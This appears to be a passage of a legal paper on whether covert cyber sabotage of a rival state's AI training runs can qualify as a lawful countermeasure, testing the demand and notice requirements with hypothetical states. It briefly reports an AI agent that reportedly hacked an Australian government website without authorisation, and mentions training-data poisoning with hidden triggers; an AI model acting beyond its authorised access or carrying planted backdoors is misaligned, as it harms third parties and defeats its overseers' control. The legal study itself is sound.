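An injured state can avoid most of these problems by keeping only the date and means of the operation secret. Beforehand, it demands an end to the intrusions, gives notice that it will take countermeasures if they continue, and offers to negotiate. Afterward, it tells the responsible state that it carried out the operation and will restore the affected systems once that state has ended the breach and made reparation. This sequence satisfies Article 52(1) and leaves little doubt about the aim of the measure.

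In an urgent case, the state could make the demand, act at once and send the notice afterwards. Dias considers this possible under the existing rules and thinks it should stop the responsible state from frustrating the measure. She also sets a low standard for the demand. She thinks it may be enough to have made a very general condemnation, an earlier protest against a recurring violation, or a collective protest through the UN, such as the General Assembly's 2022 resolution on Russia's aggression against Ukraine. This standard is more lenient than the Commission's commentary, which does not count mere criticism as a claim. But if Dias is right, the five governments that would drop the demand have little to gain from doing so, because a protest made months ago reveals nothing about an operation being planned now.

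Notice threatens secrecy more than the demand does, because the target learns from it that the state has moved from complaint to action. Dias's test for omitting notice requires, among other things, that the two states can still settle their dispute peacefully. She explains that they can if the injured state gives notice and offers to negotiate after it has acted. A state that plans never to admit the operation cannot make that offer credibly, so on her explanation the test permits late notice but gives little support to permanent silence. She does not extend the test to the demand.

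Even a late admission may provoke retaliation or confirm to other states what the injured state can do. A government can reduce these risks by making the admission privately and leaving out the technical details. If it considers even a private admission too dangerous, it is probably acting outside the law of countermeasures and has to look for another legal basis or another measure.

### Secret practice and customary law

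Could enough covert operations eventually change customary law and remove any duty to give notice? Under the method Dias sets out for identifying custom, practice includes both physical acts and official statements. Evidence that states accept a practice as law comes from sources such as official publications, government legal opinions and diplomatic correspondence.

A secret operation contributes very little under this method. Other states cannot accept or oppose something they do not know about. Even if the operation later becomes known, the act alone does not show the government's legal view of it. The government may have regarded it as self-defence, as necessity or as no breach at all. It may also have hidden the operation because it knew the operation was unlawful.

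Governments rarely, if ever, publicly call their own cyber operations countermeasures, since states seldom use the label for any measure. The United States has acknowledged offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine. Delerue (2025), in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, mentions countermeasures as only one possible justification for conduct of this kind. That justification would be open to dispute, because Russia's invasion primarily injured Ukraine, and governments disagree about whether other states may take countermeasures on its behalf.

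It is just as uncertain whether an older case was a countermeasure. In 1998 the American military struck back at the Electronic Disturbance Theater, an activist group that had tried to overwhelm the Pentagon's computers with traffic. Schmitt points out that this could have been a countermeasure only if the group had violated international law and had a sufficient connection to another state. American lawyers may not generally classify covert cyber operations as countermeasures. In his 2020 speech, Ney said that the Pentagon often could not establish a breach and attribute it to a state in time to respond, and that countermeasures were not available in such cases.

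Public statements are therefore much better evidence than covert operations. A speaker told the Council of Europe's committee of legal advisers that 35 states and two international organisations had issued positions on international law in cyberspace. Those 35 states are under a fifth of the UN's membership. According to Chen and colleagues, the states that have publicly accepted countermeasures in cyberspace are mostly developed ones. The five governments on Dias's list are too few to have removed the duty to make a demand.

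The silence of the remaining states might also count. HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States* reports a warning in the handbook that silence can sometimes amount to acquiescence. Other governments have known about the British claim since 2018 and could have objected, so their silence could support it. But silence cannot support a secret operation, because states cannot acquiesce in something they don't know about.

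Silence is weak evidence even for the public claims. Chen and colleagues list Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Pakistan among the states whose published positions don't mention cyber countermeasures. They attribute some developing countries' reluctance to worries about how to restrict such measures. China strongly opposed a UN report on the subject in 2017 but now mostly stays silent, while welcoming discussion of the limits. If a government stays silent because it fears abuse, it has not agreed that countermeasures may be secret.

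Britain, Israel and Norway deny that a state must always give notice *in advance*, but none of them publicly claims a right to hide a countermeasure from the responsible state permanently. Costa Rica's wording could cover an operation that the injured state never discloses, but only if disclosure would defeat the purpose of the measure, and Costa Rica defines that purpose as inducing the responsible state to comply.

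## What breach an injured state could cite against a foreign AI programme

A state may take countermeasures, open or secret, only in response to a breach, and it must name that breach in its prior demand. In the cyber cases that governments have discussed, the breach is usually an intrusion that the injured state wants to stop. A breach is harder to identify in a foreign AI programme, because companies and governments train AI models openly and no treaty limits the size of those models. A state that fears a rival's programme may therefore have no breach to cite.

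### Proposals to sabotage AI projects

The question has become practical because several writers on AI policy expect states to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or want them to be ready to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best-known account in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might lose control of the system, or might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Rivals would try to disable the project before it was finished, since either outcome would threaten their survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

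They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to assets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide sabotage, and some cyberattacks would leave few signs and cause little diplomatic damage.

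The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe does not depend on the target state having broken the law. In their account, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its AI project poses an unacceptable risk. In a later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They were replying in part to researchers at the American policy institute RAND, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

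Other critics mostly doubt that MAIM would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that most people consider AI training normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. They also see no step in AI development that stands out as a nuclear launch does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, adds in its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) that foreign governments would struggle to monitor any such step, partly because a model can gain new abilities after its main training has ended. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one clear line is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also think a vague line can deter, as laws that use words like "reasonable" do.

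That may be enough for deterrence, but it does not establish what an injured state can demand. One government's red line does not bind another state, however precise it is, while a court can apply even a vague standard if it binds the accused state.

MIRI's governance researchers have since worked on what a binding rule might look like. In its essay, MIRI suggests limiting things that outsiders can observe earlier, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, treats mutual threats of sabotage as a regime that states may end up in without planning to. Later that year, the team published the full text of a proposed treaty.

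### A treaty that caps training

A treaty with a numerical limit would give an injured state its clearest claim. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is much more detailed. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The cap is low by current standards, since the team estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

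The draft also confines any group of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would have to run at full speed for two years to reach the cap.

Under such a treaty, one government could tell another that a particular facility has exceeded 10^24 FLOP, cite the article that forbids this and ask it to stop the run. The first government could also cite a breach of a lesser duty, such as a failure to declare a group of chips, which outsiders could prove more easily than the exact size of a secret training run.

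The draft also requires each party to prevent prohibited development within its jurisdiction. Private companies do most of the large-scale training, and international law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to the state where it operates. Under the draft, though, a state would be responsible for its own failure to prevent prohibited development. Every other party could probably claim to be injured by that failure, as with a disarmament treaty.

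No such treaty exists, and an injured state cannot base a claim on a proposed one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement. The case for one has gained some support among lawyers. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that outsiders could verify and audit limits on development. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI.

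Even a treaty in force would bind only its parties. A state that stayed out could train a model a thousand times above the cap without breaking the treaty, and no party could demand that it comply. The MIRI draft lets parties act against such states anyway, but a clause cannot take away the rights of states that never accepted it.

A treaty may also restrict how its parties respond to a breach. Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so either state could probably block a finding against itself. As with any agreed dispute procedure, the complaining party could not avoid these steps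 by calling its response a countermeasure.

### AI development under existing law

Without a treaty, the starting point favours the state developing AI. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits the level of a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. If a state may build any number of missiles, other states can hardly claim that training a powerful model is unlawful merely because they fear what it could do.

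Two American law professors, Corn and Jensen (2023), reached much the same result for AI in *“Attacking” Big Data*, which examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data on which China trains its AI systems. The availability of self-defence or countermeasures depended on whether China's AI development was itself a wrong against the United States. In their summary in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they write that this development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, and that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either. They add that an exceptional case of intervention would perhaps allow countermeasures.

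They wrote before the debate about MAIM, and more about ordinary strategic competition than superintelligence, so their examples will seem too mild to someone who believes that a rival's project could kill everyone. Even then, a larger danger does not create a new obligation, and the injured state would still have to identify a rule that the project would break.

#### The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm

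The most promising existing rule is a state's duty not to let activities on its territory seriously harm other states. Its classic source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941 and held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged land in the United States. The duty requires diligence, meaning a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent the harm. It covers the activities of private companies as well as public bodies.

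It fits some of the fears about AI quite well. If a government lets a company run a system that may escape human control and attack other countries, it accepts a risk on their behalf without their consent. AI systems have already caused trouble abroad on a small scale. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post by Tsvetelina van Benthem on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, recounts a report from September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Van Benthem expects that similar incidents could soon involve systems that states themselves use.

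Timing is a serious obstacle. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs, which is too late if the event is a catastrophe. An injured state could argue instead that the other government has already failed to exercise due diligence, for example by never assessing the risk. The International Court of Justice accepted a similar claim in 2015. It held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road along its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The only remedy it granted for this breach was a declaration that the breach had occurred. By analogy, an injured state could demand a proper risk assessment of the AI programme, but would have much more trouble demanding that the programme end.

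The duty may also be limited to certain kinds of harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the prevention of cross-border harm apply to activities that may cause damage through their physical consequences. A runaway system that shut down hospitals might qualify. A state's loss of military or economic standing when its rival builds better AI would not, and that loss is at least half of the concern behind MAIM.

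#### Non-intervention and the threat of force

A state intervenes unlawfully if it coerces another state on matters that the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Training a model does not itself coerce anyone. A race to superintelligence might be called an intervention because the winner could eventually dictate terms to everybody, but the coercion would begin only when the winner dictated them. If a state used its model to extort a policy change from a neighbour, the neighbour would have a good claim about the extortion.

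A similar problem arises with threats of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids along with the use of force. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered whether the force a state signalled it was ready to use would be unlawful. It did not hold that possessing the weapons was itself an unlawful threat. A government might well make an unlawful threat by announcing that it would use superintelligence to disarm its rivals, but not by saying that its models were for medical research, even if other states disbelieved it.

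Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals cannot trust such assurances, giving the example of Russia hearing them from the United States. That gives Russia good reason to worry, but it is not evidence that the United States has threatened anyone. On this reasoning, the mere existence of a strong neighbour would be a breach. The rule is more of a danger to the states practising deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to disable the other's projects to be common knowledge. If that readiness includes missile strikes that self-defence would not justify, the state that announces it may be the one making an unlawful threat.

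#### Earlier hostile cyber operations

Today, an injured state could most likely cite something the other state did while building its AI, such as stealing another country's model weights. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) treats this theft as unusually serious because the thief obtains the capability itself and the owner can never recall it. By comparison, when Chinese hackers allegedly took the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the American government in 2015, they obtained information about American capabilities. A hostile state could also poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of major training datasets for as little as $60.

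Whether such acts are breaches depends on a dispute about sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful. Most Western governments require some effect, such as physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace and relies on non-intervention. Applied to AI compute, these positions give different results:

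| View of sovereignty | Copying model weights | Poisoning training data | Disabling or damaging chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and the African Union | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Effects-based view, including Japan | Probably no breach | Disputed, at least until the model malfunctions | Breach |
| United Kingdom | Breach only if it is coercive, which is unlikely | Breach only if it is coercive, which is unlikely | Breach if it is coercive or amounts to force |

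The United States has said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but it has not committed itself to a rule of sovereignty. Kurosaki points out that, as a result, if another state stole American model weights without damaging anything, the United States would have no clear basis for calling the theft unlawful, and therefore none for countermeasures.

Even where the theft is a breach, the injured state can require the other state to stop hacking, delete the weights and pay compensation, but not to close down its AI programme, because the programme as a whole is not the breach. A countermeasure could still target a data centre, especially one running the stolen model. But it would have to end once the other state had put the theft right, even if that state went on training larger models of its own.

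### When the strike is a use of force

Countermeasures may not involve force, even when the other state has committed a breach, so a state cannot make bombing a data centre lawful by first sending a demand, a notice and an offer of talks. The bombing state needs the consent of the state where the centre stands, authorisation from the Security Council, or a right of self-defence.

Missile and drone strikes are clearly uses of force, but it is much less certain when a cyber operation counts as one. A common approach compares the operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. By that test, copying files or slowing a training run falls well short, while malware that burned out thousands of chips by disabling their cooling might qualify. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. According to the Lieber Institute summary,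 many consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has officially said so. Governments have not clarified the threshold since. According to an opinion article in The National (2026), a UN working group removed a sentence from its final report stating when a cyber operation amounts to force, after some states objected.

The self-defence argument for striking AI compute is currently weak. Many states would accept self-defence against an imminent armed attack, but Corn and Jensen do not think AI development comes close to being one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to shift as governments understand the stakes. They may be right, but a prediction about future norms does not justify a strike now.

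The MIRI draft is meant to settle the question in advance. It lets parties take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against anyone credibly suspected of developing superintelligence, and bases them on Article 51 of the UN Charter. It requires a public statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, giving the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. One could argue that each party has consented beforehand to strikes on its territory. That argument is doubtful if the target state objects at the time, and the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. The argument cannot be made against a state outside the treaty. In any case, an action based on consent or self-defence would not be a countermeasure, so Article 52 of the Articles on State Responsibility would not apply to it.

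#### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran's attacks in 2026 show how different the legal questions are in wartime. On 1 March, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. According to The Intercept, Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Iranian state television said the attack was meant to highlight the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

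Iran did not claim that its attacks were meant to make the Emirates or Bahrain comply with an obligation. A legal analysis in Just Security concludes that the bombardment began an armed conflict between Iran and those two states, so the law of armed conflict governed the attacks on the data centres. The analysis does not address whether Iran was entitled to use force in the first place. Under that law, the attacker must ask whether a data centre makes an effective contribution to military action and whether destroying it offers a definite military advantage. UNIDIR notes that no public information shows whether these centres were supporting military operations. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the attacks likely war crimes.

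That body of law has its own warning rule. An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The purpose is to let people leave the building if they need to, not to give a government the chance to comply.

A state at peace cannot rely on these wartime rules to avoid Article 52. If it bombed a rival's data centre, it might well start an armed conflict, and the law of armed conflict would then apply to its conduct, but it would still have to justify its first use of force.

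### When the operation breaks no rule

Article 52 also does not apply to an operation that violates no obligation. Such an operation is retorsion at most, and the state owes no demand, notice or offer of talks. Corn and Jensen think carefully designed sabotage could qualify. They compare it with espionage, which no general rule of international law forbids as such, and find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. In their view, data poisoning would be lawful if it stayed below the level of force and did not coerce China.

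France and the African Union would reject this, because the saboteur has to enter the other state's systems without permission. The African Union speaks for 55 states, although custom does not form by majority vote. Kurosaki believes customary law is moving toward their view, and that states that now regard their own AI as a strategic asset have a new reason to join them. Britain, for example, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. EJIL: Talk! suggests that such designations may affect how the obligation to respect sovereignty applies.

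The effects-based view is still common enough that the French position is not yet clearly the law. But a state can object to most of the operations on the MAIM ladder under either view. An attack that stops a data centre from working causes a loss of function, so it breaches sovereignty even on the effects-based view. A state would need the French position only to object to the narrow class of operations that degrade a model without demonstrable damage.

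Even these may be unlawful because of their purpose. Corn and Jensen accept that corrupting data could be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions, and MAIM is meant to make a rival give up a policy it would otherwise pursue. A state that uses sabotage to change another government's mind would therefore struggle to argue that it is not intervening.

A state's position in the sovereignty dispute also affects which breaches it can cite. If a government says its own intrusion into a foreign data centre breaks no rule, it avoids the requirements of Article 52, but it cannot easily claim a breach when others steal its weights in the same way. A government that takes the French view can treat the theft as a breach, but it must then justify its own intrusion in response as a countermeasure, which means following the procedure in Article 52.

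### States A and B

A hypothetical case can test Article 52 without these threshold disputes. States A and B belong to a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft, and requires each party to prevent such runs on its territory. Either party may take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. The treaty has no other dispute procedure and no clause on protective actions, so the general law of countermeasures applies.

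B's government has secretly allowed a company to start a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips. If the chips work at 40 per cent of their top speed, the run passes the cap after about 35 hours and takes nearly five months to finish. B's breach begins when the run passes the cap and continues until the run ends.

A learns of the run in its sixth week from a former company engineer, and thermal satellite images of the site support the engineer's account. The two states are at peace, and B has neither attacked A nor hacked its systems. Both accept that disabling computers on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, so A cannot argue that such an operation would break no rule. A's intelligence service already has hidden access to the data centre's network and could interrupt the run in several ways, some of which would damage the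 chips.

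## Covert strikes on AI compute tested against the demand and the notice

State A knows about State B's secret training run and can interrupt it. Whether the interruption would be a lawful countermeasure depends partly on what A tells B and when. In the first three cases below, A interrupts the run but leaves the chips and the partly trained model intact, so B can use them again once A ends the disruption. In the fourth, A destroys the chips.

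Article 52 as written is the strictest standard for judging A's conduct, and the British position in the UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) is the loosest. Under the British position, a state may omit both the demand and the notice when a measure depends on covert cyber capabilities and omitting them is necessary. Dias takes a position between the two. She always requires a demand but sometimes excuses prior notice and the offer of talks.

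### A warns B and later admits the disruption

A publicly tells B's government that the run has passed the treaty limit. It calls on B to make the company stop, and to repair the breach by having the partly trained model deleted. It announces that it will take countermeasures if the run continues, without saying which, and offers talks. B does nothing. A then halts the run without having disclosed the date or method. Afterwards it tells B that it was responsible and what B must do to end the disruption.

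This satisfies Article 52(1), provided that A gave B time to answer an accusation it had not heard before. The Articles set no period, but arms control treaties are a rough guide. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and Scher and colleagues cut this to five in their draft AI treaty because the technology moves so quickly. A would lose little by waiting five days. In that time B's chips, at about 7 × 10^23 operations a day, would add more than three times the cap to the run. That is only about 3 per cent of the planned total, and the run has more than three months left.

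A has done more than the British position or Dias's test requires. It must still meet the other conditions for countermeasures, two of which need care here.

The chips belong to a company, and B's breach is its failure to stop that company. A's intrusion violates an obligation owed to B, so A is still acting against the responsible state, and the company's losses are a side effect. That changes if the company has its own rights against A, for instance under an investment treaty, as Corn Products had against Mexico. The data centre may also serve customers who have nothing to do with the run. Dias thinks the risk of spillover calls for more precaution in cyber operations than elsewhere. A would struggle to defend an outage that also shut down a third state's government systems.

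### A makes a demand and then stays silent

A sends the same demand but neither announces countermeasures nor offers talks. A week later the run stops, and A never admits it was responsible.

The text of Article 52 requires the notice and offer that A never gave, unless A's measure was urgent. A cannot base the urgency on the run, which has months to go. It could argue instead that B, once it had the demand, would look for intruders and close A's hidden access within days. That resembles the International Law Commission's worry that a state given notice would empty its bank accounts, but stay orders and asset freezes are measures a state normally takes at home. Extending the urgency exception from those measures to an intrusion into a data centre abroad is possible but far from obvious.

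Even if the exception applies, it probably only postpones the notice. The Commission's commentary lets a state take urgent countermeasures "even before any notification", which implies that the notification will come later.

The British position helps A more, because the operation depends on covert access. A still has to show that it needed to omit the notice, and its own demand makes that difficult. In most disputes the notice alerts the target more than the demand does, but B thought its run was secret, so the demand alone would lead it to search its networks. A notice that named no measure would have added little to the risk. The British statement covers only *prior* notice, and does not address whether A may stay silent permanently.

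Dias would let A delay the notice if sending it early would lose the access, but probably not withhold it permanently.

A can fairly say that it wanted B to comply. B received a demand a week before the run failed and will probably connect the two. But B can only guess what would end the disruption. If B ordered the company to stop and the machines stayed down, it could not be sure whom to ask for an explanation.

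### A says nothing and disguises the outage

A sends no message and makes the outage look like an equipment fault. This case is the closest of the four to the covert sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Without a demand, A does not meet Article 52 as written, even if the case was urgent. Dias's test sets a low bar for what counts as a demand, but A fails it too, because nobody has condemned a run that B kept secret.

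Only the British position could excuse both omissions. But the 2018 speech that introduced it required the secrecy itself to be necessary and proportionate to the original illegality, according to CCDCOE's *Talk:Countermeasures*, a discussion page of the Cyber Law Toolkit. A may have needed to hide its access before the operation, but it is much harder to see why A needed B to believe permanently that no operation had taken place.

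A's best argument is that it acted directly on the breach, because the violation pauses while the machines are down, whatever B believes caused the failure. But B will repair what it thinks is a fault and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model, so A would have to keep causing faults for as long as B kept trying.

### A follows every step and then destroys the chips

A makes the demand, gives notice, offers talks, waits, and then physically destroys B's 20,000 chips. A admits this at once.

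A has fully complied with Article 52 and met the procedural standards of Britain and Dias. The operation is still very probably unlawful, because no amount of warning makes up for breaching the other conditions.

A's most serious problem is the ban on force. The UK government lists physical destruction of property among the factors that can make a cyber operation an armed attack, so destroying a data centre's chips could well count as force. Dias thinks countermeasures may not involve even minor uses of force. If B treated the operation as an armed attack, A's notice and admission would help B prove that A was responsible.

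If the destruction fell short of force, though, A would have to meet the requirement that countermeasures be reversible as far as possible. Dias stresses that this is not an absolute rule. A state need not pick the *most* reversible measure, and may have no reversible one available. But if it has several effective measures and one is reversible, it must take that one. A had such a choice, because it could have halted the run without harming the chips.

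A might promise to replace the chips once B complied. Dias makes a similar point about confiscated assets, which a state could in principle return or repay. The comparison is weak because a state that confiscates property still has it or its value, while A would have to find 20,000 chips or the money for them. Damage that can't be repaired also looks like punishment.

| What A does | Article 52 as written | British position | Dias's test | Lawful countermeasure? |
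|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives full warning, halts the run for a time, admits it later | Met, if B had time to answer | Met | Met | Probably, if proportionate |
| Makes a demand, halts the run for a time, never admits it | Not met unless urgent, and then notice is probably still due later | Possibly met, if A needed to omit the notice | Probably not met | Doubtful |
| Says nothing and disguises the outage as a fault | Not met | Possibly met on procedure | Not met | Very unlikely |
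| Gives full warning, then destroys the chips | Met | Met | Met | Very unlikely, because of force and irreversibility |

### Threats made before any breach

A government that practises deterrence may think it has already given all the warning the law requires. Suppose A announced a year ago that it would disable any AI project that exceeded the treaty limit.

That announcement cannot count as the demand, because it came before the breach. Even a threat sent in the first 35 hours, before the run passed the cap, would come too early.

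The old announcement has a better claim to be notice. A told B what it would do, and B could weigh the consequences before breaking the treaty, which is arguably a better time to reconsider than afterwards. But Article 52 requires an injured state to notify the responsible state of a decision to take countermeasures, and a year ago there was no injured state and no decision. Governments also make threats that they later abandon. A court that doubted whether notice was customary law might well accept the announcement, but A would be unwise to rely on it. After the breach, A could send one message that names the run, demands that B stop it, and repeats the threat.

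A threat or demand may carry over from one breach to the next if B breaks the treaty repeatedly. The UK government accepts that brief cyber activities in a wider pattern may together form one wrongful act. Dias would look at whether the same state was responsible and how closely the incidents were linked in time and cause. Both are writing about cyber operations, but their reasoning could extend to a series of illegal training runs. If A had protested against one of B's runs and B then started another at the same site, A could argue that its earlier demand covered both.

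A more basic defect of most proposed deterrent threats is that they do not depend on a breach. A state that carried out the threat Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, against AI systems that design their successors, would be responding to conduct that was probably lawful, and announcing the response in advance would not make it a countermeasure.

They also suggest that, if other communication fails, a state can use its first acts of sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. Article 52 requires the demand to come before the countermeasure. Sabotage might warn B of what would come next, at least if A admitted it, but A would have no prior demand to justify the first operation.

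*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a threat that is easier to fit within the law. It proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. Many such thefts and attacks would be breaches of international law, and many of the responses would be retorsion, which needs no notice. The detailed policy would be largely classified, with a public version that is "deliberately less specific". The public version could still be specific enough for a notice under Article 52, but not for a demand.

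### If B can move or protect its compute

Once B receives the demand, it may try to save the run instead of stopping it. B could disconnect the data centre from outside networks within hours, and might need little longer to copy the partly trained model to another site. Moving 20,000 chips would take much longer, but B wouldn't have to move them if it had others elsewhere.

The demand still has a legal purpose, which is to give B the chance to comply. If B shuts A out and continues the run, A can still use other countermeasures, such as withholding payments. A may reasonably object that none of them would work as fast as switching off the machines. This is a drawback of the rule and the strongest practical argument for treating A's case as urgent.

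If A relies on urgency, it could deliver the demand and halt the run almost immediately afterwards. Dias would accept this in urgent cases, although the Commission expected the other state to have some opportunity to respond. A's case would be stronger if it halted the run only for as long as needed to preserve its position, sent the notice and offer of talks the same day, and ended the halt if B showed that the accusation was wrong.

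If the company sends the model to state C and continues training there, B is no longer allowing the run on its own territory, although it still owes reparation for having allowed it before. A's covert access to machines in C would violate C's rights, and B's breach does not excuse that. A has to make a fresh demand to C if C belongs to the treaty, and may have no claim against C if it does not. A can reduce this risk by asking B in the original demand to secure the partly trained model as well as stop the run.

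Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried about warnings. They think protecting an AI project against every kind of sabotage would take significant time and effort that a state in a race can hardly spare. They add that a rival confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its project while refusing transparency and talks. Their point about time and effort is fair for a whole AI programme, but B needs to close only one hidden entry point, which could take little of either. Any state may protect its computers, and a government that has just learned of a possible intruder would do so whether or not it was breaking a treaty. A refusal to discuss a specific accusation is better evidence of its intentions, because it suggests that talking will not produce compliance.

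Warnings may matter less as the technology changes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for frontier AI. It also argues that better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, leaving deterrence dependent on the threat of missile strikes. If that happens, a state that wants to act directly against a rival's compute will have few options left that the law of countermeasures permits, whether or not it makes a demand first.

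### What A must reveal about its sources

A learned of the run from a former engineer, whom B wants to identify. A does not have to name the engineer, since the UK government, Dias and others agree that an injured state has no general duty to disclose its evidence.

But A's demand has to identify the conduct, and details can expose a source even if A leaves out the evidence. Perhaps only a dozen people know the exact start date and number of chips. A can instead name the site, state that a training run there has passed 10^24 operations, and cite the treaty. If A must give a reason, it can mention the thermal satellite images, since B already knows that satellites pass overhead.

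The images alone would not prove much, because they show only that the chips are running hot, and B could answer that the company is serving users with an existing model. Only the engineer's account is evidence against that explanation. Britain said in 2018 that a state must be confident of its attribution before it takes countermeasures, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2018)*. A's difficulty is different, because it knows where the computers are but needs to be confident about what they are doing.

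An inspection could resolve this without exposing the engineer. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues protects whistleblowers and lets parties pass intelligence in confidence to a central technical body and request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The treaty between A and B has no such provisions, but A can propose an inspection when it offers talks, and inspectors can check the accusation if B agrees. A refusal would give A a better record to show a court, where A will need to prove the breach and may have to choose between disclosing its evidence and losing the case.

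### If the run turns out to be lawful

Suppose B was telling the truth and the chips were running a finished model for users. The treaty limits training, which Scher and colleagues define as any process that optimises a model's parameters. Running a finished model does not optimise its parameters, however much computing power it uses.

A's mistaken demand is not unlawful in itself. States often make claims that fail, and B can explain the mistake and carry on. If A stopped there, the procedure would have worked as intended.

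A has no defence if it has already disabled the data centre. It must end the disruption and compensate B, and B may take countermeasures of its own if A refuses. Dias notes suggestions that good faith might count in mitigation. A will struggle to avoid liability if it admitted the operation. Disguising the outage as a fault makes the operation harder to justify, but B may then never learn that it has a claim, and A may escape liability for its mistake.

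The law of countermeasures places the risk of error on the striking state, but the draft MIRI treaty would shift some of it to the target. The treaty would allow protective actions on "credible evidence" of prohibited development, and would treat unauthorised work above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. A state that acted in error might therefore still have complied with the treaty, although the Executive Council could review the action afterwards. This makes a fast response safer for the state that strikes, and leaves more of the harm from a mistake with the state that it hits.

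If the Lieber Institute summary is right that a rival's AI development is seldom a breach, then without a treaty A would usually be in this position from the start. A could follow every step of Article 52 and still be demanding that B stop something it was entitled to do.

### Where deterrence and the law part

Deterrence and Article 52 both work best if the threatening state never has to act, so both are reasons to give warning early. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to signal which developments would provoke sabotage, and to keep talking as their understanding changes. Scher and colleagues put their protective actions in the text of the treaty because they think clear incentives make the agreement more effective. Similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. A government could do all of this and still keep its methods secret, which Article 52 allows.

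Deterrence and Article 52 differ on whether the target must know who acted. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage. That is plausible, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to fund it. But the demand under Article 52 has to come from a named government, which will later have to acknowledge the measure if it wants to defend it as lawful.

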